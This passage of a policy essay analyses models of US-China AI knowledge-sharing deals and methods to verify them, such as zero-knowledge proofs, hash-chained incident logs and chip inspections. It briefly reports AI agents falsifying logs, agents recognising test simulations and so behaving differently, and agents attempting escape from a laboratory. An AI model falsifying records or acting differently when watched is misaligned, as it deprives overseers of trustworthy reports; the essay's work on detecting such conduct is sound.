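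Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough that even a distant follower would keep doing research, but not so valuable that the leader refuses to share no matter how large the gap is. If ordinary advances are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind stops doing research even without a deal. A leader may also share with a follower that is very far behind if the follower's accidents would be harmful enough.

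The stakes must also be high. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing from 4 to 1, the follower would accept the deal at every gap, but the leader would always refuse because it has less to fear from a race. A government that plays down the importance of advanced AI might therefore make a sharing agreement harder to reach.

### Cheating that the other side cannot see

So far, each state can see whether the other is keeping the deal. Stafford and Trager also examine two versions in which one state cannot.

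In the first version, the follower can do research in secret, but it has to pay for the research and cannot make full use of its discoveries without revealing what it has done. An accident would also expose it. Secret research is sometimes still worthwhile, and a leader that expects it will refuse to share. But if transformative AI is probably far off, or accidents are likely or severe, the follower does better by keeping its promise, even without monitoring.

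In the second version, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the two agree on a timetable. The leader hands over one step every fixed number of periods, and the follower resumes research if a delivery does not arrive. An unlucky leader might go so long without a discovery that it has nothing new to hand over. The follower could not tell this from cheating, so the deal would collapse. Even so, the agreement can be an equilibrium if discoveries come at a moderate rate and each is unlikely to be the last.

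These results show that an agreement can survive when one side cannot verify the other's compliance. Stafford and Trager do not test a version in which neither side can, and they accept that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating. They also argue that a leader can hide an advance only by not selling products based on it. That is doubtful for AI, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

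Real discoveries also don't come in equal steps. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all research completed before a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. A date would be easier to negotiate, since nobody would have to decide how much each discovery was worth.

### Why money may fail where knowledge works

A leader could not keep the follower out of the race with ongoing payments. The leader would advance while the follower made no progress, and eventually the gap would be so large that the follower would not race even without the money. The leader would then stop paying. Foreseeing this, the follower would return to research shortly before that point, and the leader, foreseeing that, would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so neither side would agree to the deal in the first place. A single large payment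 at the start would also fail, because the follower could take the money and race.

Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the follower close enough that its threat to race remains credible. Payments unravel when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. If discoveries are rare, however, payments can continue for so long that the follower has no reason to quit, and in some cases they work where sharing knowledge would fail.

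Free use of a hosted model teaches the follower little about building one, so, like money, it would probably do little to assure China that the benefits would continue once the United States was far ahead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about money. In its model of a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, the winner can promise part of its gains to the others through a windfall clause, and a large enough share removes the incentive to deploy first. The disagreement is about whether such a promise can be enforced. A court might hold a company to the clause, but the states in Stafford and Trager's model have no court, and a winner that dominates everyone else has little reason to pay.

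### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

When states exchange test results, each also learns how far the other has got. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

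Suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 2, and each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. Under the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to win and can be careful, so a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. But if the capabilities are public, two strong teams that find they are evenly matched will both take fewer precautions.

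In this model, public information can be safer than private information if the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. For example, with enmity halved and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when they are private.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, state *i* has this chance of beating state *j*:

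exp(*m* × *kᵢ*) / (exp(*m* × *kᵢ*) + exp(*m* × *kⱼ*))

Here *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is zero, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and if *m* is 20, the same lead gives an 88 per cent chance. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

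In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer below that. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, even against an equally advanced rival. Public information then helps mainly because states that learn they are far apart need not compete so hard.

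The effect of disclosure may therefore change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the British and American governments had reason to believe that a determined effort would succeed. Nobody knows how to measure decisiveness for AI, so it is hard to say which side of the line the United States and China are on.

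Their other historical cases are less convincing. They argue that the United States built missiles too fast because Soviet secrecy led it to believe it was far behind. But by their own figures, the United States had only 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up therefore came after the United States knew it was ahead.

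Neither model lets states make agreements. When they can, information also helps them limit their pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leading firm advances a chosen distance beyond what current safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. It can follow that rule only if it knows how far the rival has come. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises related work by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Disclosure is therefore riskiest when two governments exchange capability results without agreeing on any restraint.

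### When safety knowledge increases the danger

American officials feared that locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the same mechanism, known as risk compensation. In the model, each of two states can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it has, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait until it knows more. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing.

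In the example with fairly low enmity, the states' choices depend on how likely the powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the chance is above about 20 per cent, the leader waits for safer technology, and both states use the weaker version if the follower catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, they deploy the powerful version only if they are level. Below 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have, whatever their position.

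If the leader shares a safety method that lowers the risk from 25 to 15 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises in the example from about 4 per cent to about 16 per cent. Each use is safer, but both states now take a gamble they had previously refused. Even a method that lowered the risk to 5 per cent would raise the chance of disaster slightly, to about 5 per cent.

As with the locks, this happens only if the states were holding back and the improvement is large enough to tempt them. Bitter rivals are more likely to deploy the powerful version anyway, so sharing a safety method with an enemy can be wiser than sharing it with a state that is only mildly hostile. Stafford and colleagues still find that enmity itself never makes a race safer.

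These models suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version of the technology safer so that states prefer it. The drawback of waiting is that a rival may deploy its system in the meantime. Sharing warnings is less likely to increase the risk, because a state that learns a technology is more dangerous than it thought has a reason to hold back. This favours sharing evidence of danger before partial remedies.

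Stafford and colleagues also found that a follower can be more dangerous than an equal. If enmity is high and the follower's cruder technology has a fair chance of working, the follower may gamble on it. Helping the follower catch up could then reduce the danger, because it would be more careful. But a follower that is too weak to compete poses the least danger if it stays that way, and help might turn it into a dangerous competitor.

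*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support. It reports that participants' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponents did. Their measured attitudes to risk did not predict who would choose unsafe development, and raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence about how a state would behave, because governments have advisers and far more to lose than volunteers in a game.

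### Who pays for safety research?

Safety knowledge has many of the features of a public good, which people can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to keep from those who did not pay. Suppose a research programme costs 10 and would prevent damage worth 6 in each of two countries. It is worth 12 to them together, but neither would pay for it alone. If it cost only 4, either would pay for it if the other would not, but each would prefer to wait for the other to pay.

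Emery-Xu and colleagues also show that states can become less careful when safety depends on both of them. In their basic model, only the winner's safety matters. In an extension, the loser's tests can cause harm too, so part of the benefit of each state's precautions goes to its rival, while the state taking them bears the whole disadvantage in the race. In the simplest version, where neither state knows its capability, making both equally responsible for safety reduces the level each chooses by 45 per cent if enmity is 0.9. The model adds the two states' contributions together, which is probably too optimistic for AI, since one careless developer could cause a disaster however careful the others were.

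States and companies will still produce some safety knowledge for themselves. A company that sells a chatbot, for example, has a commercial reason to stop it from insulting customers. The shortage is likely to be worst in research on disasters that would mostly harm other people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

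Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, look to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons on applying the idea to AI. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 also called AI safety a global public good. According to Noema, they proposed that states, companies and philanthropists pay into funds for safety and verification research. The funds would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. They would address the shortage of safety research more directly than a duty to share results would. A state that must share its discoveries has less reason to pay for the research, so a sharing agreement should also settle who funds the work.

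Risk compensation complicates the idea of a public good, because a partial safety improvement can leave everyone worse off. A safety method that also makes systems more capable can do the same. A fund could account for both problems by choosing projects for their likely effect on what states deploy as well as their technical promise.

### The nuclear bargain as a test

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their main example. They argue that the nuclear powers offered civilian help because several countries could soon have built a bomb, and that most other countries accepted because they were further from building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same treaty to illustrate a different mechanism, in which countries stay out of a race because everyone knows the gap is too wide. Each explanation may hold for some members, but we cannot tell from the treaty which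 mechanism mattered more.

Nuclear weapons also differ from the model, in which the leader advances as fast as it shares and only the first to reach the breakthrough gains from it. The leading nuclear states already had the bomb, and being the sixth to get it was still worth a great deal. Civilian help could therefore bring a recipient closer to building one, as it did India, which had not signed the treaty. Stafford and Trager treat this difference as a simplification that leaves the basic logic intact. It seems more serious than that, and it is one reason for the continuing dispute, noted in *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, over whether the bargain did more harm than good.

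The threats that enforced the nuclear bargain also differed from those in the model. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes because they depended on American supplies and protection. The leader in the model can similarly threaten to stop sharing, but it keeps its own promise because the follower is able to race. Few recipients of civilian reactors could have posed a similar threat to the United States.

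Stafford and Trager's model does not cover most of the exchanges between weapons laboratories, because Russia and China did not have to give up any research in return. The nearest equivalent in the model is the harm from accidents, which gives a leader reason to help even a follower that has no chance of winning.

### What the models omit about AI

The United States and China may be too close for the deal that Stafford and Trager describe. Chris McGuire, the former American official, thinks China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and in that situation the follower refuses to stop. But a lead measured in months does not translate into steps on the ladder. If a few months are enough to reach a decisive breakthrough, China is far behind, and the United States would refuse the deal instead.

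In the models, a follower that does no research learns only what the leader chooses to share. A real follower can learn some of the rest through leaks, so it has less reason to give up its own research, and the leader's threat to stop sharing is weaker. But leaks also keep the follower close behind, which gives the leader more reason to want a deal.

Stafford and Trager allow for private research where a government can control foreign access to it, for instance through export rules. But a government can't share the knowledge just by lifting those controls, because the companies that own it may refuse to hand it over. The leading state also has several competing companies. Even if China stopped its research, these companies would keep rushing and repeating each other's experiments, so the deal would prevent fewer accidents than it does in the model.

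These models barely include domestic politics. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster and assume that democracies mind more. They find that a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy. In Stafford and Trager's model, only cheating or bad luck ends an agreement, but the American exchange with Chinese laboratories ended in a political scandal that its own work had not caused. A grim trigger also requires governments to keep punishing a breach forever. A new president who could gain by restoring the deal would be tempted to do so, and a rival that expects this has less to fear from cheating.

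Finally, the model of the sharing deal has only one follower. Stafford and colleagues extended their separate deployment model to three states and found that the safest arrangement depended on enmity and on how well the cruder technology worked. With intermediate values, two leaders and one follower could be safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie. None of these models covers the case where a leader shares knowledge with one follower while others continue to race. If the United States persuaded China to stop racing, a third country could still overtake both, so China's restraint would be worth less to the United States. Knowledge leaked from China could also help the third country, which would have promised nothing in return.

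## Checking that shared knowledge is true, complete and used as agreed

Stafford and Trager's sharing deal can survive if one state cannot see what the other is doing, but they did not test the case in which neither can. Two rivals that exchange knowledge about AI would want to know whether the shared knowledge is true, whether the other side withheld anything, and whether it uses what it receives only as promised. A state can often check that the knowledge is true by repeating the work. It can look for omissions but never be sure that it has found them all. It can hardly ever follow what a rival does with an idea, because people can copy an idea without leaving a trace and cannot give it back.

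Researchers have mostly studied how to verify limits on AI development rather than promises to share knowledge. The main surveys are *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Many of the methods they cover also suit a sharing agreement, because in both cases one state has to establish which models, data and code another state actually used.

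### Repeating the work

A government that receives a safety method can test it on its own model. If an American institute reports that a training method halves the number of deceptive answers, a Chinese laboratory can apply the method to an open-weight model and count the deceptive answers itself. It doesn't have to trust the Americans, and if they lied, it has lost only a few weeks of work. The allied testing institutes already check each other's results this way. But their differing scores for Llama show that a small difference in method can change the result, so a failed replication does not prove bad faith.

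Claims about one particular run of a model are harder to check. AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, so two honest runs may differ slightly, and a dishonest owner could blame a false result on this variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that current software for running models can still give bit-for-bit identical results if the checker knows certain key facts about the original run. A checker could then rerun some of a rival's claimed computations and treat any difference in the results as proof of a false claim.

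To do this, the checker needs the model, which the owner may want to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that both states trust not to leak, where the checker could rerun the work without taking anything away. They say this would be very difficult to achieve, and nobody has built such a centre for two rival states.

Testing a secret model raises further problems. The owner might present a less dangerous model than the one it uses, or copy the test questions. The tester might steal the model. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that addresses these problems by running only code both sides have approved and hiding the data from both. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. To use them, China would also have to trust an American chip company.

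An authentic test result can still be misleading. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors told missile types apart by measuring neutrons, and any trained expert could check the reading against an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement for AI reveals harmful outcomes before they happen. Some agents in the allied institutes' tests recognised that they were in a simulation, so a rival could truthfully report a good score for a model that would behave worse in real use.

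### Proving a result without showing the model

A model's owner can also use a technique called a zero-knowledge proof to prove a test result to people who never see the weights.

1. The owner computes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights, and hands it over. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but the owner cannot change them later without the mismatch showing.
2. The other state chooses the test inputs. It should do so after receiving the commitment, so that the owner cannot prepare a model for those inputs.
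3. The owner runs the model and writes each step of the calculation as equations.
4. The checker sends random challenges, which the owner can answer consistently only if the equations hold, apart from a negligible chance of luck.
5. The checker accepts or rejects the result, usually within seconds.

The challenges save the checker from repeating the whole calculation. Most of a model's work is computing very long sums. In a method called sumcheck, each challenge halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. For operations that are hard to write as sums, the owner proves that each input and its output appear together in a table that both sides know.

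The proof is slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights takes nearly 15 minutes for a single pass over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a test with a million tokens would take four and a half days, and frontier models are much larger. One company claims a far faster rate of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, but Xia and colleagues note that the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

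The closest prototype for an agreement between states is probably the one in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It proves how well a committed model performs on inputs an auditor chooses, without retracing how the owner trained it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took 131 seconds, counting only the operations the prototype covered. Verification took less than half a second.

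Such a proof shows that the result came from the committed model, but not that a company's customers or an army use that same model. To show this, the owner would have to prove regularly that answers from the system in use also come from the committed weights, which would multiply the computation needed. These proofs now suit occasional tests of small models, and no two governments use them to check each other.

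### What an incident log can prove

An agreement on incidents could use the same idea of a commitment. Each developer keeps a log and computes a hash of every entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a comma. Each entry also contains the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry would change every later hash. Every evening the developer sends the latest hash to the other government. The hash does not reveal the entry, especially if the developer adds random text to prevent guessing. If the governments later disagree about an incident, the developer shows the entries, and the other side recomputes the hashes and compares them with those it received at the time.

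This proves that the entries existed on a certain date and that nobody has changed them since. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that it does not prove they are truthful. Still, a company could not quietly rewrite its account once an incident became embarrassing, and an agent that got into the log could not change old entries unnoticed. Such tampering is a real concern after OpenAI's agents falsified logs in July.

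The chain cannot show that the developer recorded every incident. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases. In the first, two incidents happen and the log records both. In the second, a third incident also happens, but the developer leaves it out. The log is the same in both cases, and all the hashes match. Someone who sees only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they cannot correctly certify that it is complete, even if it carries stronger signatures.

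The remedy is a second record that the company does not write. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points that an agent has to pass to act, such as when it uses a tool or sends a message to another agent. The recorders number their entries so that a missing one is noticeable, but they cannot record what happens on a route they do not monitor. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) explains that existing public logs can prove that an entry is present and that nobody has rewritten the history, but the rules on which events to submit must come from elsewhere. For the United States and China, those rules would start with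 a shared definition of an AI incident, which the two countries do not have.

When an AI incident harms someone abroad, the victim often has a separate record of it. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, the hospital has its own logs. But if an agent tries to escape from a laboratory and fails, nobody abroad has a record, even though such a near miss could be the best warning of what the next model might do. Hash-chained logs are an established technology, but using them as a check between states on AI incidents is only a proposal.

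### Looking for what the other side left out

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They call them layers because each could expose a violation that another missed.

| Layer | How it works | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they run for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but states could probably get around them |
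| Network taps | Devices intercept data between chips and look for differences from the declared work | Proposal that needs new devices and analysis methods |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices help check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Proposal with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Ready to set up for AI; in use in finance |
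| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Ready to set up for AI; used in arms control |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use |

The technical layers can help show whether a state has declared its large projects. They are much less useful for finding an unreported incident or an unpublished safety result, which may exist only as a short document. To learn about these, the other state depends mostly on people who are willing to disclose them.

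Whistleblowers need a safe channel and a reason to use it. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he suggests adding asylum for the whistleblower's family. Wasil and colleagues warn that a government might cut employees off from inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a possible remedy. Even with these measures, whistleblowing would probably reveal more about the United States than about China, because American employees can go to the press or to Congress, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a hidden incident would risk a charge of espionage.

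Detection from outside works best for large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling similar to that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In a test cited in the paper, an automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

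To hide a site, a state could also put it underground and release the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think nobody can rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If another state found one, it would know that its partner had concealed a project, but not what the scientists there had learned.

Inspectors could go inside the sites a state has declared. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to ensure that none leave. To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would need "compute accounting", in which the owner lists all the chips' work and the inspectors rerun a sample to check the list, then calculate how much computing time remains unexplained.

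Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 7 million. The missing 200,000 chip-hours are only about 3% of the total, but at the chip speed Scher and colleagues assumed for their draft agreement, they are enough for about 7 × 10^23 operations. A training run of that size would be below the agreement's threshold for a ban but about 70 times its threshold for reporting. Such inspections have only been proposed for AI. In arms control, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so.

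### Ten concealed incidents

A simple calculation shows how far a state can rely on leaks. Suppose each concealed incident has a 20 per cent chance of coming to light, whatever happens to the others. One incident then stays hidden with probability 0.8. For ten incidents, the probability that all stay hidden is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent. A state that wanted to hide many incidents would therefore probably lose at least one of its secrets. It would have a good chance of hiding one grave incident, since that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The figure of 20 per cent is only an illustration, as nobody knows the real one.

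The assumption that the incidents are independent matters at least as much. A single ministry may use the same small group of people to keep all ten secret, in which case the incidents would tend to come out together or not at all, depending on whether a member of the group defects. The table keeps the average chance for each incident at 20 per cent and changes only how the incidents depend on one another.

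| Assumption | Chance that none of the ten surfaces |
|---|---|
| Each incident surfaces independently | 11% |
| Secrecy is equally likely to be weak (35% chance for each incident) or strong (5%) | 31% |
| Secrecy is equally likely to be weak (40% chance for each incident) or perfect (0%) | 50% |
| All ten surface together or not at all | 80% |

Dependence also changes what a government should conclude when no incidents surface. Suppose Washington at first considers it equally likely that Beijing has concealed ten incidents or none, and then none surfaces. If incidents surface independently, the probability that Beijing is hiding ten falls from 50 to about 10 per cent. If secrecy may be perfect, as in the third row, it falls only to about 33 per cent.

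Dependence between incidents helps the investigator when discovering one leads inspectors to others. If each incident first has an independent 20 per cent chance of surfacing, the chance that all of them stay hidden is still 11 per cent, but when any do surface, inspectors find more. An agreement could encourage this by letting a state that finds one hidden incident inspect the other state's wider records.

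Adding a second method helps if the two methods fail for different reasons. If a state hides ten incidents, and whistleblowers and victims' records each have a separate 20 per cent chance of revealing each one, the chance that all ten stay hidden falls from about 11 per cent with one method (0.8^10) to about 1 per cent with both (0.64^10). Combining whistleblowers with interviews might help less, because both depend on the same employees. States will also tend to conceal the incidents least likely to surface, so an average detection rate based on known cases would overstate the chance of discovery.

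Random checks avoid much of this problem, but only where a full record exists. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that computes hashes of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner stores the data, and the other state receives only the hashes. Later it selects some of them at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with this probability:

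1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand. The formula is the same as for the ten incidents, but here the inspector picks the records at random, so the owner cannot steer the checks towards honest ones. The device is still only a design, and it cannot detect an incident that leaves no trace in the traffic.

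### What the recipient does with the knowledge

Governments have long checked how buyers use sensitive goods. Under the American Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues describe, officials check the buyer of military equipment before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. They can visit the buyer to see whether the equipment is there. An official can't check a training method this way, because it has no location and a recipient that passes it on still has it.

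No survey of verification deals mainly with promises about the use of shared knowledge. The closest is Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research, because promising to use a method only for safety amounts to banning other research with it. He cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two major language models took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and he knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. A Chinese laboratory could receive an American safety method, promise to use it only for safety, and secretly test whether it also makes models more capable.

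Inspectors have the best chance of catching a forbidden method when a developer tests it at scale. Developers have to do this because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, and the clusters of chips they need are harder to hide. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of all training on monitored clusters. An AI program could read the code and report only whether it contains a forbidden method, so that the inspectors would not see the rest. Both sides would have to trust that program and make sure it was given all the code.

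Even a match might not prove that the recipient misused shared knowledge. The recipient could say, perhaps truthfully, that it found the method itself or read about it in a public paper. Scientists often make the same discovery independently. A developer can also alter a borrowed method until it no longer resembles the original. Ideas carry no mark comparable to those that sometimes let chemists trace a sample of uranium to its source.

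Scher also lists cheaper measures. Companies could keep records for inspectors, or have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. He considers such statements ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They might work against a company that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge, because a false signature could end an employee's career, but a government that orders the misuse can protect everyone who signs.

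Some promises require a state to use what it has received. If the United States gave China a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, it would want Chinese companies to install it. It could check a public chatbot fairly easily by sending harmless test requests that the filter should block. It could not test a military system this way. Similarly, American specialists could not tell whether China guarded its nuclear material better after their demonstration in Beijing.

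A state can rarely detect misuse of shared knowledge and can never reverse it, so it has to decide before sharing whether it could accept the worst likely use. It can still limit its losses by sharing in small instalments and stopping if it becomes suspicious.

### Openness against security

A state that checks a rival's claims also learns other things about the rival. Bucknall and colleagues note that an inspector counting chips could also learn which security systems protect the building. A detailed incident log likewise reveals a developer's defences. The more thorough the verification and the more valuable a state's secrets, the more that state risks by being checked.

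Zero-knowledge proofs and the secure gateway reduce this conflict as the nuclear laboratories' information barriers do, by disclosing an answer without the data behind it. But both sides now have to trust the equipment. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found that no single technique can rule out hidden flaws in a chip if the attacker is highly capable. In their design, the two sides never have to trust the same processor. A passive splitter in the optical cable lets the owner see exactly what the other state receives and check that only hashes leave the building.

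The owner could still try to smuggle out data by varying the timing of messages or filling unused fields in them, so the gateway also rewrites those fields and evens out the timing. Even if the gateway works perfectly, the owner has to keep the original data for as long as it may need to prove compliance, and that archive would be worth stealing.

People who report hidden incidents can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement, so Baker and colleagues want such reports to be narrow in scope and not public. Scher warns that a government could misuse monitoring for political repression, for example by searching for dissidents with software meant to detect forbidden experiments.

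Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the technical methods that would let rivals check more while revealing less still need years of research, and argue that physical access can often replace them in the meantime. Governments that want an agreement soon would therefore have to admit inspectors, which is politically harder than accepting a mathematical proof. If they wait for the technology, AI systems may by then do most research and run on small groups of chips, which Scher expects would make secret projects much harder to find.

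### The four kinds of knowledge compared

| Kind of knowledge | Is it true? | Is it complete? | Does the recipient use it only as promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Usually easy to check by repeating the experiment | Hard to check, since outsiders rarely see failed or unpublished work | Hardly possible to check, since small experiments leave no visible trace |
| Risk knowledge | Partly: others can repeat tests of open models and compare incident reports with victims' records | Partly: victims and whistleblowers reveal some omissions, but few near misses | Hardly: an attack may show that someone misused a report, but seldom who |
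| Development knowledge | Yes, but a full check may require an expensive training run | Hard: a missing step may look like the recipient's own mistake | Hardly for small experiments; partly for large training runs at monitored sites |
| Safety technology | Partly: the recipient can test what it does, but may miss a backdoor | Partly: a missing part often shows in use, while a known weakness may not | Partly for hosted services and public products; hardly for copied programs or military use |

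Development knowledge is the hardest to judge for completeness because so much of it is tacit. If China followed an American training recipe and got a weaker model, the Americans might have left out a step, or the Chinese engineers might have lacked practice in a step the recipe described. The Americans could find out which by sending an engineer to watch the next attempt, but that engineer would pass on the skill that the United States has most reason to keep, and would also see how a Chinese laboratory works.
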